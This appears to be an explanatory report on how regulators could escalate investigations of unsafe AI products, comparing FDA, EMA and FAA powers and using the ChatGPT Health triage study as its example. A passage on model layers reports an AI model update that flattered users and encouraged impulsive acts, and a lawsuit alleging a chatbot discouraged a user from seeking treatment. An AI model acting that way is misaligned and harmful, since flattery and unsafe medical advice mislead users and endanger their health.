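# Graduated investigatory powers for AI regulators: from suspected defect to compelled remedy

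## What a graduated investigation is

A graduated investigation is an inquiry into a possibly unsafe product in which the regulator's powers grow stronger as the evidence does. The regulator usually begins by asking the maker for documents. It may then examine and test the product, restrict its use while questions remain open, and finally order the maker to fix or withdraw it. An escalation ladder is an ordered set of such powers, and each power is a step. Drug, aviation and vehicle regulators have worked this way for decades. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) are still acquiring comparable powers, and must use them on products that a company can alter in a day.

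### A suspected defect on the first day

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Less than seven weeks later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it often failed at triage, the judgement of how urgently a patient needs care. They tested it on 60 short patient descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race, sex and access to care, and whether relatives or friends played down the symptoms. For each version, the chatbot had to choose one of four recommendations, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

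A regulator reading the study on the day of publication would have had good reason to worry but very little to act on, partly because every patient was fictional. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI harms. Its entry on the study, *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026), classes it as an "AI Incident" on the ground that use of the tool had led to harm. Counting such entries as injuries would therefore include simulated cases.

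Real users could do better or worse. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which people took medical scenarios to chatbots and then chose what to do. Only 43% chose correctly. One participant who mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had" was told to go to the emergency room, while another who left that phrase out was told to take aspirin and stay home. OpenAI responded that the researchers had used an older version of ChatGPT and that some of the problems had since been fixed.

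The 51.6% is also a poor guide to how common the fault is. It comes from four of the 60 descriptions, and those four cover only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, so even a rare fault would matter, but only the company's records could show how many of those people describe an asthma attack.

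The next question is what caused the failures. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the unmodified versions of the same descriptions to six other models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original question format, the models under-triaged 8 of 48 emergency responses (16.7%). When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer in prose, the rate rose to 50%. With the rewritten cases and a one-letter answer, it was 21%. Many of the prose answers scored as errors told the patient to be seen that day, and to go straight to the emergency department if a home test came back high. The judges scored that advice as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who audited the scoring doubted that the asthma cases should have been labelled emergencies.

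This weakens the headline number but does not rule out a defect in the product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. Each format also produced a new response, so they could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring. The fault might lie in the model, OpenAI's instructions to it, the exam-style question, or the answer key.

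A regulator also couldn't easily tell whether a later fix had worked. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a comparison of newer models on breathing complaints, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses. That is a lower rate than 33 of 64, but the questions were different, so the comparison can't show that anyone repaired the original fault. To show that, an investigator would need to run the same test on the old and new versions.

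### What there is to examine

A chatbot has several layers, and a fault can occur in any of them. The underlying model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The provider (the company that develops and markets the system) usually adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users do not normally see, and may add filters that block or supplement answers. Outside developers often use the model through an API, an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs without revealing the model's internal workings. The provider may also hold logs of users' prompts and the answers they received, which are the most direct evidence of how often something goes wrong in use. Training records show what data and feedback shaped the model, and internal test results can show what the company knew before release. An investigator who can only send prompts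 will learn much less than one who can also read the logs or inspect the weights, and researchers have begun to measure the difference.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a chatbot with messages from a fictional 27-year-old who had thoughts of taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the model or a separate filter caused the difference, but inspecting the system's code and configuration would probably settle the question quickly.

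The provider can also change any of these layers without changing the name users see. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. By then, GPT-4o in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out. A tester who started on 26 April and finished a week later could have tested two different models.

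The health feature has the same problem. OpenAI opened it to users across the United States on 23 July 2026, five months after the triage study (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026), free users get GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol. The day before the launch, Scott Winters, a former pastor, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o talked him out of seeking treatment before a near-fatal blood clot in the lungs in 2025. He wants the court to halt the health feature until an independent audit shows that it is safe. OpenAI denies the allegations. Because the feature doesn't run on GPT-4o, auditing it might reveal little about what happened to Winters. To establish a cause, investigators need the provider to preserve the old version, with its system prompt and settings, from the first day.

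### Defects, breaches and triggers

A defect is a property of a product that creates an unreasonable risk, whether or not the maker broke a specific rule. A regulator could find that ChatGPT Health had a defect without citing a rule on how many emergencies a chatbot must recognise. Conversely, a company that files a required document late has broken a rule, though its product may be safe.

American vehicle law treats safety defects separately from failures to comply with a standard. Counsel Stack's online text of *49 U.S.C. § 30102* defines a defect to include any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. This is circular, so the definition depends on the neighbouring one of motor vehicle safety, which the U.S. Code (2011) ties to protecting the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents". Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. § 30118* requires the Secretary of Transportation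 to notify a manufacturer after an initial decision that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails to comply with a standard. Either finding is enough to require notice, so a car can meet every standard and still be defective.

Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a legally binding directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. The second half of this test fits AI surprisingly well. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a fault in the weights is present in every copy from the start, though a fault in one product's system prompt may exist nowhere else.

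Drug regulators start from something weaker, a safety signal. The *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted a 2010 definition from an international working group. A signal is information that suggests a new, possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, and that is likely enough to be true to justify checking. A regulator with a signal has a reason to look but has not yet found anything wrong with the drug.

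The three terms therefore require different levels of evidence. The triage study was plainly enough to establish a signal on the day it appeared. Before calling the fault an unsafe condition or an unreasonable risk, a regulator would need to know most of what was still unknown that day: how often the fault occurred in use, how serious the harm could be, and what was causing it.

### The five parts of a step

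Each step in a graduated investigation has a trigger, a power, a standard of evidence, safeguards for the company and a deadline. The notice to a vehicle manufacturer under section 30118 shows how these elements work together.

| Part | What it settles | In the vehicle notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What allows the regulator to act | Results of testing, inspection, investigation or research |
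| Power | What the regulator may do, and what the company must then do | Formal notice to the manufacturer, which opens the way to an ordered recall |
| Standard of evidence | How sure the regulator must be | Enough for an "initial decision" that a defect or breach exists |
| Safeguards | How the company can protect its interests or object | The manufacturer sees the information behind the decision and can argue against it before a final one |
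| Deadline | How long each side has | Notice immediately after the initial decision; no date for reaching that decision |

The last row matters most for AI. Section 30118 requires the Secretary to send the notice at once but sets no deadline for the work before it. That may be tolerable for a car, which stays much the same for years unless its maker updates the software. For a chatbot that changes every few months, an investigation without a deadline may end with a finding about a model that nobody uses any more. Short deadlines, however, leave the company less time to answer and the regulator less time to find the cause.

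More intrusive powers ought to require a higher standard of evidence, because a company can lose its product through a mistaken recall but only some staff time through a mistaken request for documents.

### Why most cases settle low

The best-known theory of graduated enforcement comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They described enforcement as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, where most cases end. Warnings and penalties come above it, and at the top the regulator takes away the firm's licence. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up when the firm refuses to cooperate and moves back down when the firm cooperates. Braithwaite had argued earlier, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, for enforcement that is "contingently tough and forgiving".

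The top of the pyramid works mostly as a threat. Suppose a firm can fix a fault for $1 million, and would lose $10 million if the regulator escalated to the top. If the firm puts the chance of that at one in five, refusing costs it $2 million on average, so it fixes the fault. If it puts the chance at one in twenty, refusing costs $500,000, so it fights. The firm's estimate of how likely the regulator is to escalate therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty. Braithwaite wanted a range of lesser sanctions as well as a big one because a regulator that can only close the firm will hardly ever do so over a moderate fault, and firms know this.

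The theory does not rest on firms' calculations alone. Many firms comply because they think they should, and a regulator that opens with penalties may lose their goodwill. Gunningham (2023) describes the rival approach, deterrence, as accusatory, adversarial and focused on establishing guilt for past wrongdoing. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argues that a tax office people regard as legitimate rarely needs to use coercion, though taxpayers know that it could.

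The same reasoning applies to investigation. A provider that knows the regulator can later demand its logs, or test the weights itself, has less to gain from answering the first letter vaguely. Without those powers, answering the letter would be close to voluntary.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive. John Braithwaite keeps a list of supporting studies, including a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime, but he is the theory's author, and the review does not directly test whether starting low and climbing works better than starting in the middle. Agencies have also found gradual escalation hard to carry out. Braithwaite has since narrowed the claim, accepting in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* that a violent peak can backfire, so a harsher peak does not always produce more cooperation at lower levels.

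### Objections to climbing slowly

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that a regulator should respond not only to a firm's attitude but also to how the firm operates and understands its situation, the institutions around the regulator, how well the regime is performing, the different logics of regulatory tools, and changes in all of these. This matters for AI because a provider may be willing to help and still not know why its model tells an asthmatic to wait a day. Penalising that provider for a bad attitude would be absurd, but leaving the case at the persuasion stage because its attitude is good could be dangerous.

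Evidence, as well as the company's conduct, should be able to move the regulator up the ladder. This fits naturally with a defect law, under which the regulator must decide whether the product is dangerous, because a cooperative company can have a dangerous product. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid is mainly about what to do with a firm that breaks rules, but an investigator on the first day does not yet know whether anything is wrong.

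Speed is the harder problem, because enforcement in the pyramid model always begins at the bottom, as *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* summarises it. Where one failure could kill many people, a regulator may not get a second chance to be firm, and months of persuasion would be reckless. Braithwaite answers that starting low is only a presumption, which a regulator can set aside when the danger is great. That seems right, but the regulator would have to recognise the danger early, when it knows least. Some of the checking could also happen before release. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may warrant evaluation before it reaches the market, as medical devices do.

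The other answer is the interim measure, a temporary restriction that the regulator imposes before it has finished investigating. This lets the regulator reduce a risk before deciding who was at fault, but it can still do harm. Switching off ChatGPT Health in February 2026 would have stopped the bad asthma advice but also removed a tool that handled the textbook strokes correctly. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that advice from such tools is "substantially better than nothing". A narrower order could have required the chatbot to recommend emergency care to anyone whose inhaler had repeatedly failed, while investigators worked out what had gone wrong. Some of those visits would have been unnecessary.

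## Drug regulators since 1938

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one of the longest series of escalating powers of any product regulator. Congress added many of these powers only after patients had died or a court had shown that the agency lacked them.

### Powers that followed failures

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the medicine for safety. FDA could seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

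According to FDA's history of the period, a new drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) credits the deaths with hastening its passage. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of June 1938 required a company to send FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Sales could begin after 60 days unless FDA objected. If new evidence later showed a drug to be unsafe, the agency could suspend it, but only after offering the company a hearing.

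The Act's power to inspect factories proved weak. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that the head of an apple-processing company could not be convicted for refusing to let inspectors in, because the Act did not make clear that refusing was a crime. Congress fixed the wording in 1953 and also required inspectors to give the company a written report of certain problems they observed. This requirement is the origin of today's Form 483.

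The next large change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in an estimated 10,000 or more babies, most of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, but the company applying to sell it had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors. Under amendments that Congress passed in October 1962, a new drug needed FDA's positive approval, and its maker had to show that it was effective as well as safe. Companies also had to report adverse events. FDA could now withdraw approval for lack of good evidence of effectiveness, and the Secretary of Health could suspend a drug at once if it posed an "imminent hazard" and hold the hearing afterwards.

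That last power is the closest thing in drug law to a full interim measure. Health secretary Joseph Califano used it in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, and four decades later that was still its only use.

### Vioxx, 2000 to 2004

FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. In March 2000 Merck received the first results of a trial comparing Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. In November 2000 Bombardier and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

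The signal was strong, but its cause was unclear. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does, and the trial had no placebo group to show whether Vioxx harmed the heart or naproxen protected it. FDA's advisers discussed the results in February 2001. In October 2001 the agency sent Merck a draft label that warned of the heart risk, and they negotiated for about six months. The label they agreed on in April 2002 put the heart findings under "Precautions", a less prominent section than "Warnings".

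A trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The trial compared Vioxx with placebo in 2,586 patients. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported 1.50 such events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after the first signal, and FDA never ordered it to do anything. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because they extrapolated it from relative risks.

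Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2005 that the agency could not dictate the wording of a label and had to negotiate it. According to FDA (2013), these negotiations were often long, and the agency had few tools to end them. Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which let FDA order label changes, studies of drugs already on sale, and programs to control their risks.

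The new label power would have helped less with Vioxx than this history suggests. It might have shortened the six months of negotiation by about three months, but FDA had already taken about a year and a half after the first results to propose a label. Ordering a placebo-controlled heart trial in 2000 might have made more difference, although that trial would also have taken years.

### The ladder today

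The lowest step is the adverse event report. A company must tell FDA within 15 days of learning of a serious and unexpected reaction. Analysts then look for drugs for which an unusually large share of reports mention one reaction. Suppose 30 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention liver failure, compared with 5,000 of 1,000,000 reports about other drugs. The ratio is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6. A common rule of thumb is to flag a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three cases and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

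The ratio compares reports with reports, so it does not measure how often a drug harms patients. News coverage can also inflate it. The 2007 Act therefore required FDA to build a system, now called Sentinel, that searches insurance claims and health records covering more than 100 million people. These records show how many people took the drug, which FDA cannot learn from the reports alone.

FDA can also ask for documents, and a dispute over the drug Tavneos shows how much depends on what it asks. Tavneos treats a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, and FDA approved it in October 2021 based on one trial with 331 patients. According to FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2026), the trial's first analysis, in November 2019, was not statistically significant on the main measure (p = 0.1025). Staff at ChemoCentryx, the developer, then looked at data showing who had received the drug and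 picked nine patients for reassessment. Five patients on the drug moved from "not in sustained remission" to "sustained remission", and the result became significant (p = 0.0132).

In December 2020 FDA, worried about this kind of bias, asked when the trial's data had been finalised and unblinded. The company gave only the date on which it had locked the database for the second time. FDA learned of the first analysis from an expert report that plaintiffs filed in a shareholder lawsuit in May 2025. On 23 July it requested emails, raw data and a full account. Amgen, which had bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts 30 days later, though it maintains that the reassessments were appropriate.

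The second request worked because FDA knew what to ask for. An AI regulator that asks a provider whether it tested a model for some fault may likewise get an answer that is true only of the final round of tests.

FDA inspectors can enter a drug factory without the owner's consent. If they see possible violations, they list them on Form 483 before they leave. FDA normally considers the company's reply before deciding whether to send a warning letter, provided the reply arrives within 15 working days. A warning letter also gives the company 15 working days to respond. The letter warns of possible enforcement but is not an order, so ignoring it is not a separate violation. However, FDA publishes the letter, which can worry customers and investors.

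Congress set stepwise limits on FDA's power to order studies. FDA may order a study to assess a serious risk only if it first finds that adverse event reports and Sentinel would not be enough. It may require a clinical trial, which is slower and more expensive, only if a less demanding study would not be enough. Once FDA orders a study or trial, the company must propose a timetable and report on its progress.

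The FDA can also require a risk program for a drug. Thalidomide is back on sale under one, as a treatment for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, and women who could conceive must take pregnancy tests.

| Step | Company's deadline | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a serious, unexpected reaction | 15 days | Regulation |
| Reply to Form 483 | 15 working days | FDA practice |
| Reply to a warning letter | 15 working days | FDA practice |
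| Ordered study | A timetable for each study | Statute, with no fixed length |
| Ordered label change | 30 days to answer | Statute |
| Risk program for a drug already on sale | 120 days to propose one, or less if FDA requires | Statute |
| Proposed withdrawal | 30 days to request a hearing, 60 to submit evidence | Regulation |

These deadlines mostly bind the company. FDA has no general deadline for deciding whether a signal is real, and none for finishing a withdrawal.

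### The label change, day by day

The procedure for label changes is the most tightly timed part of the ladder. It begins when FDA decides that the label should include new safety information, which can come from a trial, adverse event reports, published research or a fresh analysis of old data. The timetable below follows FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guide for companies, and assumes that FDA and the company disagree and each takes all the time allowed.

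| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | FDA sends a letter with its proposed wording |
| 30 | Last day for the company to submit a new label or a rebuttal |
| 60 | Discussion ends, unless FDA extends it |
| 75 | Last day for FDA to order the change |
| 80 | Last day to appeal |
| 90 | Last day to submit the ordered label |
| 105 | FDA has generally approved it |
| 115 | The new label should be on the company's website |

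A company that ignores the letter loses its right to a discussion, so FDA can issue the order on day 30. A company that accepts the wording can use it as soon as FDA receives the new label. The process can run past day 90 because FDA can extend the discussion without a fixed limit, and an appeal stops the clock until the agency decides it. Penalties start at up to $250,000 per violation, and a company that still refuses cannot lawfully ship the drug across state lines.

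FDA rarely has to order a labeling change. FDA's *Safety Labeling Change Orders* lists 70 orders from its drug centre between July 2008 and March 2026, only six of them since the start of 2018. Fifty-two of the 70 concerned generic drugs. One of the others concerned Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women, whose maker had disagreed with FDA about a warning on alcohol. The low count fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory that regulators get better results from the lower steps when the top step is credible, but the count would also be low if FDA mainly proposed changes that companies were happy to accept. FDA does not routinely publish the letters that start the process, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

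The procedure also relies on the product staying the same. A company can't make important changes to a drug's formula without FDA's approval, so the drug in pharmacies on day 90 is the same one the warning described. Software is much more likely to change in that time, and FDA can approve a plan for future changes to an AI medical device in advance.

### Makena, 2019 to 2023

Withdrawing a drug against its maker's wishes takes far longer. In February 2011, FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, through accelerated approval, which lets a promising drug on to the market on condition that its maker later confirms the benefit. The evidence was a trial of 463 women in which 36.3% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo.

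On 8 March 2019 the manufacturer, AMAG, announced that the follow-up trial of 1,708 women had failed. Of the women on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5% on placebo, and the babies did no better. In October FDA's outside advisers voted nine to seven in favour of withdrawal. The company reasonably argued that women in the second trial were at much lower risk than those in the first, where 30.7% of the placebo group had given birth before 35 weeks. Makena might have helped only the women at highest risk, but nobody had shown that it did.

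FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena on 5 October 2020, 577 days after the trial result was announced. Covis, which bought AMAG soon afterwards, asked for a hearing. FDA granted the request in August 2021 and held the hearing in October 2022, when advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. In March 2023 Covis offered to take the drug off the market voluntarily, with time to wind down sales. FDA refused the extra time and withdrew approval on 6 April 2023. Doctors had been able to prescribe Makena for the 1,490 days since the trial result.

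FDA's only emergency power was for imminent hazards, and it did not fit Makena because the main complaint was that the drug didn't work. FDA had no intermediate power to halt new prescriptions while the hearing was pending. In December 2022 Congress replaced the hearing for accelerated approvals with a shorter process of written appeals, public comment and a meeting with the Commissioner. *FDA’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals* (Karst, 2026) reports that FDA now wants a similar process for companies that dispute its refusal to approve a drug.

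Tavneos went through ordinary approval, so the older procedure applies. FDA asked Amgen to withdraw the drug, and BioCentury's *Asking Amgen to withdraw Tavneos, FDA revisits years-old data issue* (2026) reported in early February that the company had declined. FDA formally proposed withdrawing approval on 30 April 2026, 281 days after its July 2025 information request. By then it had also identified cases of serious liver injury, some fatal. FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* (2026) explains that the drug stays on sale until the company removes it or the Commissioner orders it off. The deadline for Amgen's evidence moved from 29 June to 29 July, and Amgen (2026) submitted its case on 23 July.

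### What FDA still cannot order

FDA cannot order a recall of most drugs. Its 2025 budget request to Congress lists the exceptions as biological products, such as vaccines, and, since 2018, controlled substances, such as opioids. If a controlled substance is likely to cause serious harm or death, FDA can order companies to stop distributing it at once and must offer them a hearing within 10 days. It can only ask companies to recall other drugs. FDA told Congress that the great majority agree, but that some refuse or delay for a long time.

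If a company refuses, the agency can warn the public or ask a court to have the drugs seized. It can also detain suspect drugs that inspectors find, normally for up to 20 days. Withdrawing approval makes further sales illegal but does not oblige anyone to collect the pills already in pharmacies and homes.

Members of Congress have tried for years to give FDA the power to order recalls of all drugs. Brennan (2017), in *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA's Arsenal*, describes one such bill, and FDA itself requested the power for fiscal 2025. The request is missing from FDA's *Summary of FY 2026 Legislative Proposals* and from the 27 proposals for fiscal 2027 that Karst lists. The closest item on Karst's list is a power to pull products whose makers fail to report where their active ingredients come from. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from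 Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 18 March and sent to committee, would extend FDA's recall power over controlled substances to all drugs.

FDA has been more persistent about records. In all three of those budget requests, it asked for explicit power to make companies keep the data behind a medical product for as long as the product is on the market. It often discovers fraudulent data only after approval, when the evidence may be gone. AI investigators will face the same problem with old model versions.

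### The European timetable

The EMA assesses drugs for the whole European Union, and the European Commission makes the binding decisions on those with an EU-wide licence. A national regulator or the Commission can start an urgent procedure when it thinks a drug may have to come off the market quickly. The EMA's safety committee then has 60 days after receiving the information to make a recommendation, though it can set itself a shorter deadline. A second committee then has 30 days to adopt a position. For a drug with an EU-wide licence, the Commission must then issue the decision, so the process takes somewhat more than 90 days.

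A country that considers action urgent doesn't have to wait for that. It can suspend the drug on its own territory immediately, as long as it tells the Commission, the EMA and the other member states by the next working day. The Commission can also ask for temporary measures across the Union. Regulators can therefore take interim action on suspicion, with a fixed timetable for confirming or lifting it. American drug law has no comparably routine power.

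Europe's non-urgent route can also be faster than the American one. According to EMA's *Tavneos* (2026), EMA opened its review of the drug on 29 January 2026, about six months after FDA's information request. On 25 June its committee recommended revoking the licence, and the Commission revoked it on 4 August, 187 days after the review began. On 31 August, Wexler reported in *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy* that American and British regulators were still deciding.

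Part of the difference is when the company makes its case. The EMA hears from it during the review. In the United States, the drug centre first finishes its assessment and proposes withdrawal, and only then can the company request a hearing before the Commissioner. The European route is quicker but gives the company no separate hearing after the regulator has set out its full case.

### How long drug regulators take

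*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers withdrawals worldwide between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the adverse reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and the middle half of the drugs took between one and 15 years. This delay did not consistently shorten over the decades. An earlier study by Onakpoya and colleagues examined 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. In 47% of cases, more than two years passed between the first reported death and the withdrawal.

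Both studies measure delay from the first report, which may be one doctor's account of one patient, so some of the delay is time when nobody could reasonably have acted. They also include only drugs that came off the market. A regulator that acted on every first report would have been early to act on all 462 products, but it would also have banned many useful drugs.

Other researchers measure time from approval, which shows how long dangers stay hidden or unaddressed rather than how fast regulators respond. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Thirty-two per cent later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or a public safety notice, and the median time to the first such event was 4.2 years. Lester and colleagues (2013) found that FDA's safety-related label changes in 2010 came a median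 of 11 years after approval. About half of those changes were based on adverse event reports.

The 90 days of the label procedure are short compared with these figures, and shortening them further would save little time. Most of the delay comes earlier, while drug regulators wait for enough evidence to start, or later, if the company contests a withdrawal.

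## Aviation regulators since 1958

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has an interim measure that it regularly uses, which American drug regulators mostly lack. It can ground every aircraft of a type within hours, before anyone knows what went wrong. In January 2024 it did so the day after a panel blew out of a Boeing airliner in flight. After the first fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, however, it waited 135 days to ground the type, acting only after a second fatal crash in 2019.

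### One agency gives orders, another finds causes

Congress created the agency that became the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. The new agency ran air traffic control and wrote safety rules, but Congress left accident investigation with a separate body, the Civil Aeronautics Board. The danger of having one body do both had been clear since 1935, when a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The government bureau responsible for the radio beacons investigated and blamed the airline and its crew, while a Senate committee blamed the beacons.

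The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over investigations in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also includes the FAA. A 1974 law made it fully independent because its investigators may have to criticise the department's agencies.

The NTSB identifies the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The Department of Transportation must answer a recommendation within 90 days and may reject it. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the NTSB recommended changes to the lock. The head of the FAA settled for the manufacturer's promise to send airlines instructions that they were not required to follow. Two years later a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had not received all the changes lost its cargo door near Paris, and 346 people died.

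The NTSB has only a few hundred staff, so under its party system the manufacturer, the airline and the unions lend technical experts to the investigation. The FAA always takes part, but lawyers and insurers may not. The parties learn the facts early enough to fix problems before the final report, but the manufacturer is helping to investigate its own product. The NTSB therefore writes the analysis alone, and it can punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024 it ended Boeing's access to evidence from the door-plug investigation after a company executive discussed the case with reporters.

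The NTSB can also subpoena witnesses and records if a company does not cooperate. Two months after the door-plug accident, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that Boeing had still not named the 25 workers on its door team. Boeing then supplied the names. It also told investigators that it had no record of the work on the plug and had recorded over the security video, so a subpoena could not have produced either.

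Federal law bars lawyers from using any part of an NTSB report in a suit for damages, although courts admit the facts that its investigators collected. Without this rule, engineers would have reason to treat every answer they gave investigators as testimony against their employer. The rule also means that victims' families must prove the cause again with their own experts. Proposals for an AI safety board copy much of this design.

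### The FAA's ladder

The lowest step is a report from the company. Since 1970, FAA rules have required manufacturers to report certain failures, such as fires and faults that interfere with control of the aircraft (FAA, 1970). The report is due within 24 hours after the company determines that the failure has occurred, so a company that is slow to reach that conclusion is not late. Under the current wording, reproduced in training material from ARSA (2023), an association of repair stations, a report due on a weekend can be submitted on Monday. Airlines report failures too, and FAA's *Aviation Safety (AVS) Service Difficulty Reporting System* (2024) describes the central database that collects such reports.

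FAA engineers then estimate the risk. For large airliners, they multiply together the number of aircraft, the hours they fly, the chance of the failure and the chance that it ends in a crash. The FAA can subpoena more evidence, and it can reinspect an aircraft or a manufacturer at any time without first suspecting a fault.

The FAA's main remedy is the airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly an aircraft that does not meet the directive's terms. The FAA must always find an unsafe condition before it issues a directive, but the public has less opportunity to comment before issuance in more urgent cases.

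| Step | What the FAA needs | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Failure report | Nothing; the duty is the company's | 24 hours after the company determines that a failure occurred |
| Subpoena or reinspection | A safety purpose | No fixed deadline |
| Proposed directive | An unsafe condition | Public comment first, usually for 45 days |
| Immediate directive | An unsafe condition and good cause to skip prior comment | In force on or soon after publication, with comments afterwards |
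| Emergency directive | An unsafe condition that cannot wait for publication | In force when the operator receives it |
| Emergency suspension of a certificate | A safety emergency | In force at once; the NTSB must decide an appeal within 60 days |
| Emergency grounding order | A safety emergency | In force at once; 60 days to ask a court for review |

An airworthiness directive binds whoever operates the aircraft, so the FAA doesn't need the manufacturer's agreement. When an AI model runs only on its provider's servers, the provider is both manufacturer and operator, and one order would reach every copy. If the public has already downloaded a model's weights, an order to the provider would not reach those copies.

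Manufacturers, airlines and pilots all need FAA certificates. The FAA must normally hear a holder's objections before suspending a certificate, and an appeal to the NTSB puts the suspension on hold. In an emergency the suspension starts immediately, but the holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency, and the NTSB must answer within five days. The FAA has also used powers of this kind against a whole aircraft model. After a DC-10 lost an engine and crashed in Chicago on 25 May 1979, killing 273 people, the FAA suspended the design's certificate on 6 June and restored it on 13 July.

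### The 737 MAX, day by day

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's approval. On Lion Air flight 610, the sensor was wrong, and MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to keep the nose up.

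*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) covers much of what followed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and its judgements are harsh, but its chronology rests largely on internal documents and interviews.

| Day | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard |
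| 8 | 6 November | Boeing issues a bulletin pointing pilots to an existing emergency checklist |
| 9 | 7 November | An FAA emergency directive makes similar instructions compulsory |
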